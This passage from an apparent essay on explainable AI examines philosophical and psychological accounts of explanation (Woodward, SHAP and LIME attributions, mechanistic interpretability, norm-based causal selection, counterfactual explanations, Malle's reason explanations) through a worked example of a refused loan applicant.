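Skow, in *Causal explanation*, thinks Lewis's account may be too permissive. If Skow breaks a window with a bat, "the window broke because there are no ghosts" rules out one possible causal history, so on Lewis's account it should count as an explanation. A defender of Lewis could reply that the statement only sounds wrong because everybody already knows there are no ghosts. Skow answers that if physics taught us that a radium atom's decay has no cause, we would learn something surprising about its causal history, but this doesn't seem to explain why the atom decayed. Similarly, Ana may be glad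 to learn that the model ignored her savings, but that isn't why the lender refused her.

### Asking what would have made a difference

James Woodward holds that an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, his account requires a true generalisation that links a cause to an effect, the actual value of the cause, and information about how the effect would change if someone intervened on the cause. An intervention is a change that can affect the outcome only through that cause, as in a well-run randomised experiment.

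This handles both failed derivations. Changing the income on Ana's file from 34 to 44 thousand raises her score to 4.0, but changing the day of her application doesn't affect it. If a clerk overwrites the score, Ana's employer still pays her the same salary, so the score doesn't explain her income.

Woodward requires only generalisations that hold over some range of interventions, not laws of nature. Hooke's law, for example, correctly gives the force from a stretched spring until you stretch it so far that it breaks. Ana's formula meets this requirement because it holds for any figures a clerk might type in.

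Skow argues that Woodward may demand too much. He imagines breaking a window with a bat while his confederates wait to break it at the same moment and in the same way if he doesn't. "The window broke because I hit it" still seems a perfectly good explanation, even though the window would have broken without him. A lender could create such a case unintentionally. Its fraud team might already have decided to block Ana if the model passed her. Her low score would then explain the refusal, even though a higher score wouldn't have got her the loan.

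Other critics, Franklin-Hall and Weslake, object that Woodward's standard always favours the most detailed account, because it answers the most what-if questions. If they are right, the standard would rank an account of every internal step of a network above any short statement about the inputs, which is hard to reconcile with what people can use.

### Dividing the result among the inputs

Feature attribution puts numbers on some of Woodward's questions. Take a reference applicant who earns 42 thousand, has missed no payments and has five years in the job. This person scores 4.2 + 1.0 = 5.2, which is 2.2 more than Ana. The attribution divides that gap among the three inputs:

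- Income: 0.1 × (34 − 42) = −0.8
- Missed payments: −1.0 × (1 − 0) = −1.0
- Years in job: 0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4

The contributions add up to −2.2. Each one also shows the effect of a single change. For example, if Ana had earned 42 thousand and nothing else had been different, her score would have been 0.8 higher.

This is easy because the formula only adds things up, so each input has the same effect whatever the others are. But the decision also depends on a cut-off, so an input that makes no difference to it alone can be decisive in combination with others. Starting with the reference applicant and swapping in Ana's figures shows this.

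| Figures taken from Ana | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | Granted |
| Income | 4.4 | Granted |
| Missed payment | 4.2 | Granted |
| Years in job | 4.8 | Granted |
| Income and years in job | 4.0 | Granted |
| Income and missed payment | 3.4 | Refused |
| Missed payment and years in job | 3.8 | Refused |
| All three | 3.0 | Refused |

None of Ana's figures alone is enough to get the reference applicant refused, so it isn't obvious how to divide responsibility for the refusal among them. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley solved the same kind of problem: how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. His method averages how much each player adds on joining the group, over every order in which the players could join.

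Ana's three figures can enter the calculation in six orders. In four of them, the missed payment changes the decision from a grant to a refusal. Income and years in the job each change it in one order, where the missed payment comes first and that input comes second. The missed payment therefore gets two-thirds of the responsibility, and the other two inputs get one-sixth each. Income mattered twice as much as years in the job for the score, but they mattered equally for the decision. Both attributions are correct, so anyone who gives one to Ana has to say whether it is for the score or the refusal.

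Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP, a widely used attribution method, on Shapley's idea in 2017. The number of combinations in an exact calculation grows quickly, from eight with three inputs to more than a million with twenty, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or exploits the structure of the model. SHAP also commonly averages over many reference cases instead of using one. Swapping figures between people can produce combinations of values that hardly ever occur, such as a teenager with thirty years in the job, and the attribution then depends partly on the model's output for these unrealistic applicants.

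LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the one people want to understand. It can be accurate for small changes to the input and badly wrong for large ones, and someone has to decide which changes count as small.

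For SHAP and similar methods, the equivalent decision is the choice of reference case. It can change the result completely.

| Reference case | Reference score | Income | Missed payment | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant (42, none, 5) | 5.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Ben (34, none, 3) | 4.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Carla (46, one, 2) | 4.0 | −1.2 | 0 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
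| All zeros | 0 | +3.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +3.0 |

Ana's income counts against her in the first row, makes no difference in the second and counts strongly in her favour in the last. Every row is arithmetically correct. Each reference case acts as a foil. The comparison with Carla now shows that Ana's extra year in the job helped her, whereas the list of contrastive causes did not show whether a difference helped or hurt her.

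Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, examine the philosophical assumptions behind such methods. They classify Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, as "postmodern" and conclude that it can explain an input only relative to a reference point. For Ana's loan, using a row of zeros as the reference would mean comparing her with someone who has no income and has never held a job, though engineers who use zeros or a blank image may think of the reference as a technical default.

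### Looking inside a network

An attribution treats the model as a black box whose inputs can be adjusted. Philosophers known as the new mechanists instead explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts of a system, what those parts do and how they are organised. To explain how cells make proteins, for example, a biologist would describe the ribosomes and other molecules involved, and how they bind and move.

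The new mechanists and their critics disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Carl Craver called the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gave channels in the cell membrane a role without describing the molecules that open and close them. Critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation.

The corresponding research on AI is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the working parts of a trained network. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue for it over what they see as XAI's divide-and-conquer strategy. They think explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how the whole system works, and that people need to know this to judge whether it is safe.

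What researchers can conclude about a part of a model depends on the kind of evidence they have. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that declines harmful requests, and sorts the evidence by the same three levels of causal reasoning that Miller adapted from Pearl. If activity in one layer predicts when the model will decline, researchers can conclude that the information is present there, but not that the layer produces the behaviour. If they alter that activity and the model declines more often, they have found an effect on the prompts they tested, but they haven't shown that this is *the* mechanism or that the effect will hold against new attempts to trick the model. To explain why the model complied with a particular harmful request, they would have to know which change would have made it decline that request.

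Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often have evidence at one level but describe it in the language of a higher one. Claims about circuits, groups of connected components that seem to carry out a task, are a typical case. Disabling a circuit may change the model's behaviour, but other circuits might pass the same test. Woodward's demand for interventions therefore applies inside the network too, and a single successful intervention usually leaves more than one possible explanation.

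### Finding one pattern for many outputs

Philip Kitcher thought that whether a derivation is explanatory depends on how much else people can derive in the same way. On his unificationist account, science explains by repeatedly using a few strict patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many phenomena. Newton's followers, for example, could use the same laws to work out the paths of planets and cannonballs and the rise of the tides.

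Kitcher used this to show why the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. People can explain the size of almost anything by describing how it came to exist and what has happened to it since. Deriving sizes from shadows would add another pattern without yielding new conclusions. Likewise, an account of jobs and wages covers everybody's income, while deriving incomes from loan scores works only for people who have applied to Ana's lender.

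The solar system seems to be a counterexample. Physicists can derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, and the present positions from the future ones. The two patterns are equally economical and use the same laws, but most people would say that only the first explains anything.

Neural networks also do poorly on Kitcher's account. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, applies it to a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The network does only this narrow task, and deriving its outputs requires all its weights as premises, of which networks of this design have roughly 11 million. Prasetya concludes that such a network offers no unifying explanation unless somebody finds a small set of principles from which the weights follow. Ana's formula is much more economical, with three weights and a cut-off for every decision, but it too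 covers only one narrow task.

A surrogate model can provide a shorter description. For example, a page of rules could replace a network's 11 million weights and give the same answers in most cases. Those rules would unify many outputs, but they wouldn't be the rules the network follows.

### Whether an approximation explains the model

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a network can be explained without an approximation. They examine four accounts of explanation, including the deductive-nomological and the causal-mechanical, and find that a complex explanation is still an explanation. If you replace one law in a derivation with ten laws that jointly entail it, the derivation is harder to follow but still valid. The network's weights and its input therefore already explain its output. People still lack understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues use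 "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

Prasetya accepts Erasmus and colleagues' reasoning for those four accounts but objects that Kitcher's account gives the opposite result. Their conclusion also depends on accounts with known defects. If a derivation can explain an output while including an irrelevant fact, such as the day of the week, then having a derivation for every network output isn't very reassuring. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that their argument might inherit such problems, but maintain that an explanation doesn't have to be deep or satisfying. Their distinction is still useful because it shows that much of the demand for "explainable AI" is for something a person can understand.

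Andrés Páez thinks traditional explanations of opaque systems are impossible and that researchers should aim for understanding, which simpler surrogate models can provide. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter compare surrogates to scientific models, which are useful within limits that users must know. Will Fleisher calls a surrogate a model of a model. Physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes and ideal gases, which don't exist, so an inaccurate surrogate isn't necessarily worthless. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, agrees that researchers in explainable AI are broadly right to put ease of interpretation ahead of completeness.

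But this comparison can't justify every inaccuracy. To identify harmless falsehoods, Michael Strevens starts with a full causal account of an event and removes or loosens whatever the event didn't depend on. Ana's income of 34 thousand and her missed payment guarantee a refusal as long as she has fewer than eight years in the job, so the explanation doesn't need to say that she has exactly three. A surrogate that put the figure at five would be inaccurate about her but would still correctly explain why the lender refused her. A surrogate that attributed the refusal to her savings would be wrong about what made the difference, so it couldn't be defended in the same way as a frictionless plane.

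It can be hard to tell which kind of surrogate you have. Suppose a researcher knows only the decisions on Ana, Ben and Carla. "Refuse people with a missed payment and an income below 40 thousand" fits all three. So does "refuse people with a missed payment and more than two years in the job", which gets the effect of job length backwards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats all explanations of models as surrogates that answer a chosen set of causal questions. If those questions can't separate two incompatible surrogates, both will score equally well. In this example, one more question would show that the second rule is wrong. An applicant with Ana's income, one missed payment and one year in the job scores 2.6, so the lender would refuse them, but the second rule would grant the loan. With a large network, though, researchers may not know which question to ask.

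*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that critics in medicine call explanations added to a black box after the fact "fool's gold". They argue that these explanations give doctors a false sense of understanding and make them less critical of the system.

Rudin's solution is to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She argues that any approximation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched it would make the black box unnecessary. If the approximation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is among the 10% it gets wrong. For example, "The lender refuses people who have missed a payment" is right about Ana and Ben but wrong about Carla.

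This argument would be weak if simple models were much less accurate than complex ones, but Rudin says they don't have to be. She finds that the two often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. Her best-known example is a short set of rules based on age, sex and criminal record, which predicted rearrest in one Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score.

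Her argument is convincing for credit scoring, which uses this kind of data. It helps much less with language models, because nobody has a short set of rules that could replace one. Mattioli and colleagues add that even when a model is accurate and interpretable, a complete explanation of it would usually be too much for a person to take in. Ana also can't choose which model her lender uses. If it is a black box, she may have to settle for an approximation, and the officer should at least tell her that it is one.

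Replacing the model wouldn't prevent another common mistake, which is to treat a fact about the model as a fact about the world. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if a model were perfectly accurate and its explanation perfectly faithful, scientists couldn't conclude from this that nature works the same way. An accurate model's outputs match what happens, and a faithful explanation describes what the model computes, but the world may still produce the outcome by a different process. Scientists can use the model to form a hypothesis, which they then have to support with other theory or test by experiment.

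Likewise, even if Ana's formula predicted defaults perfectly, that wouldn't show that missed payments cause defaults, because irregular work might cause both.

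## Choosing which causes to mention

A faithful account of a model's output can still be far too long. Even in Ana's case, the loan officer could mention her income, her missed payment, her three years in the job, the cut-off of 4.0, the person who set the cut-off, and whatever made her miss the payment. When people explain things to each other, they usually mention only one or two causes. The psychologist Denis Hilton charted more than 20 events and 30 causes behind a fatal car accident in a story only a few paragraphs long. People tend to pick similar causes from such lists, so their choices can't be arbitrary.

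### Unusual conditions

When people explain why the Challenger shuttle exploded, they mention the faulty seal and not the oxygen in the air, although the shuttle couldn't have exploded without oxygen. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people look for a condition that is abnormal given what they and their listener already know. The faulty seal was abnormal because most shuttles don't have one, whereas every shuttle launches into air that contains oxygen. People don't seem to choose the cause they are most certain of, since, as Miller notes, the oxygen was a known cause and the seal only a likely one.

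If most applicants have no missed payments and many earn about 34 thousand, someone explaining Ana's refusal would probably mention the missed payment. This is a prediction from Hilton and Slugoski's theory, and they weren't studying loans.

Whether something seems abnormal also depends on what people compare it with. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, argued that people construct the norm on the spot, from similar experiences they remember and alternatives they imagine. An officer who mostly sees spotless files would find Ana's missed payment unusual, but one at a lender that specialises in bad credit might not.

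Cheng and Novick (1991) proposed instead that people compare how often the effect occurs with and without a possible cause, within a "focal set" of events that the context suggests. Oxygen is present at every launch in the set, so it makes no difference and counts only as an enabling condition. For Ana, the focal set might be applicants with her income and her time in the job. One missed payment raises their chance of refusal from 0 to 1, while income can't make a difference because they all earn the same.

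Both accounts explain why people leave out the oxygen. But people rate a cause more highly when it is unusual, even if it has the same effect, and the difference between the two frequencies doesn't depend on how rare the cause is.

### Events people can imagine undoing

Researchers also study selection by asking people how an outcome could have been avoided. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version Jones had left work early, and in the other he had taken an unusual, scenic route home. Participants then completed a sentence beginning "if only", as his family might have. Most readers of the first version wished he had left at his usual time, and most readers of the second wished he had taken his usual route.

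When participants imagined being the teenager's relatives instead, they more often undid something the teenager had done. If the same is true of loans, people who think about a refusal from Ana's side will tend to focus on what she could have done differently, rather than on the lender's cut-off.

People also prefer to mentally undo events that somebody controlled. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi, who gets home late and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence. They were less inclined to undo a stop that an asthma attack had forced on him. In a similar study with several voluntary stops, Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne found that participants were more likely to name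 a stop as a cause if it was inappropriate, such as stopping for a burger.

The evidence that people prefer to undo recent events is less direct. Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram found that participants acting as teachers chose easier exam questions if the students had already studied than if they hadn't started. The researchers inferred that a teacher who chooses last expects more of the blame for a hard exam, because people treat the latest event as the one that could have gone differently. Hilton and colleagues later found little preference for recent causes over earlier ones of the same kind. Their participants thought ice on a road explained an accident better if someone had deliberately sprayed water there than if the water came from a storm.

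### Broken norms

"Abnormal" can mean rare or against the rules. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, argue that people combine the two into a single judgement of how normal something is. They begin with an earlier experiment about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down a message and has none left. Participants agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did.

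Participants may only have been saying whom they blamed. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers, two stories in which nobody was to blame for the outcome. In one, a patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. In the other, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch a battery at once, when only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each factor caused the outcome.

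| Story | Factor that broke a norm | Factor that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Pens | Professor: 5.2 | Assistant: 2.8 |
| Drug | Doctor: 3.9 | Pharmacist: 2.5 |
| Machine | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 |

The philosophers showed the same pattern, so the result is probably not just due to laypeople confusing causing something with being to blame for it.

Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to things worth changing. For a student who fails a test, it is more useful to reflect that she would have passed if she had drunk less the night before than that she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher. Correcting an abnormal factor usually works in other cases too, and is less likely to cause new problems than adding a second abnormality to cancel the first. By this reasoning, "you missed a payment" is a good explanation for Ana, because paying on time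 will help her with almost any lender.

### When either cause would have been enough

People don't always favour the abnormal cause. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and that normal alternatives come to mind more readily. When they imagine the cause absent, they check whether it was necessary. When they imagine it present, they check whether it would have been sufficient even if other things had been different. The strength of a cause C is then:

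strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is how normal C is, taking both frequency and rules into account. If the outcome needs both C and another cause A, then C's necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A), so its strength is 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A). If either cause is enough and both are present, C's necessity is 0 and its sufficiency is 1, so its strength is P(C).

Given Ana's three years in the job, both her income and her missed payment were necessary for the refusal. Suppose the missed payment has a normality of 0.1 and an income like hers has a normality of 0.5. Then the missed payment has a strength of 1 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.95, and her income has a strength of 1 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55.

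Dan has an income of 24 thousand, two missed payments and three years in his job. He scores 2.4 − 2.0 + 0.6 = 1.0. He would score 3.0 if he had no missed payments, or if he earned 44 thousand. Either problem alone is enough to get him refused. With the same normality figures as before, his missed payments have a strength of 0.1 and his income has a strength of 0.5, so people should name his income.

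Icard and colleagues tested this reversal in two experiments. They recruited 480 people for each and analysed the answers of those who passed comprehension checks, 426 in the first and 370 in the second. In one story from the first experiment, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector needed two people to go off, and others that one was enough. The story also varied whether Billy was supposed to be there. The second experiment replaced rule-breaking with unlikely events. Participants again rated causes from 1 to 7.

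| Kind of norm | What the outcome needed | Norm broken | Norm kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Both causes | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule | Either cause | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Both causes | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either cause | 3.89 | 4.67 |

When either cause alone was enough, breaking a norm made Billy seem less of a cause. This is hard to explain if people simply treat the person they blame as the cause. Blame may still play some part, since the effect of rule-breaking was smaller in the one story with a good outcome. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a study with 1,008 participants, also confirmed the formula's prediction that breaking a norm raises someone's causal rating more when the other person breaks one too.

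These experiments measured agreement with statements such as "Billy caused the motion detector to go off". Choosing what to tell somebody is a different task, though the two are probably related.

### One cause or several

People also like explanations with few causes. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall described a woman who was tired, nauseous and gaining weight. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. But a single cause is more probable than three coinciding, so participants may just have been choosing the most likely explanation.

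Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, separated simplicity from probability in four experiments. Participants diagnosed aliens with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each. Lombrozo told some participants how common the diseases were, and sometimes made the pair more probable than the single disease. Participants generally didn't switch to the pair until it was about four times as probable. Those who favoured the single disease also remembered it as more common than it was. Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity to estimate probability when they don't have clear information about it.

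People don't always prefer simple explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for them when one or two causes had to explain two separate effects, a weaker preference when the causes had to explain one effect, and a preference for complex ones under a third arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations often fit the evidence less well, which gives people a reason to want complex ones.

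Simplicity is a reasonable guide when you have to guess what happened, but the loan officer doesn't have to, because the lender can run the formula. So a short explanation will save Ana effort, but its shortness is no evidence that it's true. In Dan's case, an explanation is wrong if it suggests that a single cause would have been decisive.

### Why a statistic doesn't satisfy

If the officer tells Ana that the lender refuses 80% of people with her income, she will probably ask why. Miller takes an example from John and Susan Josephson, in which someone draws a red ball from a bag of red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" explains why the person drew a red ball, but it doesn't explain why that ball is red. That requires a cause, such as someone having painted it. Miller adds his own example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% won't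 satisfy her. Hearing why most students did so badly would be better, and hearing what she got wrong would be better still.

Hitchcock and Knobe's account of causal knowledge suggests why. If people who were beaten as children are more often violent as adults, you can use this correlation to predict who will be violent, but not to work out whether protecting children from beatings would prevent the violence. Similarly, the 80% figure might help Ana predict another refusal, but she can't learn from it whether earning more would change the result.

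Miller's claim that causes explain better than probabilities rests here more on examples than on experiments comparing the two. It also concerns explanations of a particular event. If Ana instead wants to know whether the lender's policy is reasonable, she needs default rates.

### The nearest input that changes the answer

A program can't rely on a sense of what is unusual, so it needs an explicit rule for choosing causes. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a decision with a small change to the input that would have reversed it, such as "If your income had been 44 thousand, you would have got the loan." According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), these counterfactual explanations have become the standard way in machine learning to help people understand decisions made about them. They take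 little computation and don't require anyone to examine the model's internal workings.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell treat finding the explanation as an optimisation problem. The software looks for an input x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input x′, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises altered inputs whose output misses y′, and the second penalises those far from x. Increasing λ gives the first term more weight, so the software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

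The distance d has to put thousands of income and years in a job on the same scale. One way is to divide each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants and add up the results. The second column below shows the distances for the three single changes that would each bring Ana to 4.0, using spreads of 10 thousand in income, 0.5 missed payments and 4 years in a job. The other two columns show the distances when one of those spreads is different.

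| Change | Original spreads | Income spread of 5 | Missed-payment spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 34 to 44 thousand | **1.0** | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Missed payments from 1 to 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **0.5** |
| Years in job from 3 to 8 | 1.25 | **1.25** | 1.25 |

The model and Ana's file are the same in every column. With the original spreads, the software returns the change in income, while a person would probably mention the missed payment. If the applicants' incomes were more alike, the software would return the years in the job instead.

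In the last column, the missed payment is chosen when the number of missed payments varies a lot among applicants, because a difference of one then counts as small. People would mention it for the opposite reason, that it is unusual.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell measured spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. If more than half of the applicants have no missed payments, the deviation for missed payments is zero. The software would then have to divide by zero, so an engineer must choose another figure, and that choice can determine which explanation Ana gets.

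The result also depends on how the software combines the distances. If it adds them, the nearest solution changes only Ana's income. If it squares them first, two small changes count as a shorter distance than one large one, and the nearest solution is an income of about 40.1 thousand with just under five years in the job. Huang and Grote note that researchers disagree about whether similarity between inputs has a sensible definition.

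### Changes a person could make

If the software may suggest only things that Ana can still do, it has to drop the missed payment, which she can't undo, and return her income or her time in the job. If she wants a loan within a year, she can't reach eight years in the job either. But she will have four years by then, so she would need an income of only 42 thousand.

Huang and Grote use "recourse" for advice that helps someone get a better decision in future. Such advice answers a different question from why the person was refused. The applicant can't undo the missed payment, but it's still one of the causes of the refusal. A lender that reports only feasible changes might never mention it, or the applicant's age or sex, which the applicant can't change either.

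Some methods return several counterfactuals, so that people can choose one that suits them. DiCE, which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, favours sets of counterfactuals that differ from each other and are close to the original input. Its measure of diversity for two counterfactuals a distance d apart is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². With the original spreads, counterfactuals with incomes of 44 and 44.5 thousand are only 0.05 apart and score 0.09. A counterfactual with an income of 44 thousand and another with eight years in the job are 2.25 apart and score 0.91. Ana would learn more from the second pair. Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien argue that diversity matters because people need real options, which differ in how long they take and what they cost.

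Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a change to an input may not correspond to any clear action, and that the spread of the data doesn't show how hard a change is for a particular person. An action can also alter other inputs or affect other parts of the person's life, and a lender may have replaced its model by the time the person has acted.

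Suppose Ana follows the advice and finds a new job that pays 44 thousand. Her time in the job falls to zero, so she scores 4.4 − 1.0 + 0 = 3.4, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed 50 thousand. The original statement, that she would have got the loan with an income of 44 thousand, was true with everything else on her file unchanged, but the most obvious way to earn more is to change jobs, which also resets her time in the job.

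Waiting may be easier than the software suggests. If Ana's pay rises by 1 thousand a year, her score rises by 0.3 a year, and she will pass after four years instead of five. To give reliable advice, the lender would need to know how jobs and wages affect each other, and something about Ana's life. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan see this as a dilemma, because collecting that information would intrude on the people the explanation is supposed to help.

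### What people get out of counterfactuals

People seem to prefer counterfactual explanations to causal ones even when they learn no more from them. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne asked 127 participants to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Counterfactual explanations ("if this had been different, the decision would have been different") improved predictions compared with no explanation, but no more than causal ones ("because of this") did. Participants nevertheless found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more.

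Lenart Celar and Byrne (2023) followed this up with four experiments on 731 people, using decisions about drink-driving and chemical safety. Counterfactuals again didn't help people predict the AI's decisions any better than causal explanations did, but they helped more when people had to make the decisions themselves. The researchers suggest that a counterfactual makes people think about both what happened and what could have happened. Counterfactuals may therefore have an advantage, but it depends on the task, and participants' satisfaction wasn't a reliable sign of it.

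Preferences also vary with the situation. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to rank six kinds of explanation for an AI decision. Overall, participants ranked complete explanations as the most sufficient, understandable, useful and trustworthy. The exception was a refused loan, for which they preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with an applicant who got the loan. This fits the idea that someone who has just missed out wants to know what would have changed the decision.

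Some participants in that study judged an explanation by whether it mentioned a factor they already considered important. One wrote that "not being employed is the most critical problem". Plausible explanations can therefore get high ratings from these participants even if they are not faithful.

### Should explanations of models be selective?

The way people select causes doesn't show that software should do the same. The best argument for copying them is that selection saves effort and that the abnormal cause is often the one worth changing. The saving in effort is hard to dispute for a model with hundreds of inputs. But Miller describes an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which leaving out causes had drawbacks. Participants received song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the causes they covered. Accurate but incomplete explanations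 were the least popular and led to the most requests for clarification. Explanations that were both accurate and complete gave people the best understanding of the system, though they took more effort.

The second part of the argument assumes that what needs to change is something about Ana. Suppose instead that the lender gives too much weight to time in a job, which harms everyone who has recently changed employers. That weight is the same for every applicant, so it is a normal condition, like the oxygen at a shuttle launch. Someone who looks for what was unusual about each refusal could explain thousands of refusals without mentioning that weight.

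Selection also makes it easy to hide a cause on purpose. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan amount. This is true, but the lender leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man.

Even an honest choice of cause can mislead, because listeners draw conclusions from it. *Learning from explanations* reports an experiment in which people who knew how a situation worked used an explanation to infer how normal the mentioned cause was. If the officer says "because of your income", Ana may conclude that her income is unusually low for an applicant. But the software may have chosen income only because incomes vary so much that 10 thousand counts as a small difference.

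One partial remedy is to mention that there were other causes. The psychologist Thalia Vrantsidis, who has studied the preference for simple explanations with Lombrozo, told Neuroscience News that thinking about absent or unmentioned causes can reduce errors from oversimplifying. The officer could easily list all three changes for Ana in one sentence. With a larger model, the officer could at least tell her how the software chose the change it reported. Huang and Grote go further and suggest letting people test a limited number of changes of their own. The woman in Martens and colleagues' example could then change "female" to "male" and see whether the result changes.

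## Giving reasons, as people do for their own actions

People usually explain their own decisions by giving reasons rather than listing causes. If the loan officer had turned Ana down on her own judgement, she would probably mention something she believed ("I didn't think you could keep up the repayments") or wanted ("I have to keep our losses down"). The psychologist Bertram Malle has a theory of when people explain behaviour this way. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can explain a model's output by giving reasons.

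### Causes, reasons and what lies behind them

In Malle's theory, the kind of explanation people give for behaviour depends on whether they think it was intentional. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, give the example of Anne, who studies all night for a test because she wants to do well, and is then nervous about the result because she wants to do well. Both explanations cite the same desire, but it was her reason for studying, because she chose to study in light of it, and only a cause of her nervousness.

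People can also explain an intentional action by citing what led to the person's reasons, which Malle calls the causal history of those reasons, or what enabled the person to succeed.

| Kind of explanation | What it explains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unintentional behaviour | Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well |
| Reason | Why someone chose to act | Kim didn't vote because she didn't trust any of the candidates |
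| Causal history of reasons | How someone came to have their reasons | Kim didn't vote because her whole family is apolitical |
| Enabling factor | How someone managed to do what they intended | Anne finished the test because she had practised working quickly |

Anyone who explains an action by giving a reason assumes that the person who acted was aware of the reason and that it made the action sensible. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room" doesn't make sense as a reason if Anne didn't know he had helped. A causal history can explain an action even if the person was unaware of it. In an example from Knobe and Malle, Jessie punishes her son for breaking a window. She may have thought "he broke the window, so I should punish him", but she didn't think "I am a tyrant, so I should punish him", even if her tyrannical personality led her to do it.

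The wording of a reason also reveals what the speaker thinks of it. "She turned on the sprinkler because the plants were dry" suggests that the speaker agrees the plants were dry, while "because she thought the plants were dry" suggests some doubt.

### Explaining yourself and explaining others

In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's actions to personality. Textbooks came to treat this as firmly established. But when Malle combined the results of 173 studies, he found almost no such difference, with an average between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations.

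Malle and colleagues looked for differences that their own theory predicted. They combined nine studies with over 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations, and found that people explaining their own behaviour

- gave more reasons and fewer causal histories than people explaining someone else's (a difference of 0.69 standard deviations)
- cited more beliefs and fewer desires (0.40)
- more often left out phrases such as "I thought" when they cited a belief (0.45).

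In one of these studies, 139 students explained something they had done and something another person had done. For each intentional action of their own, they gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories. For other people's actions, they gave 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories.

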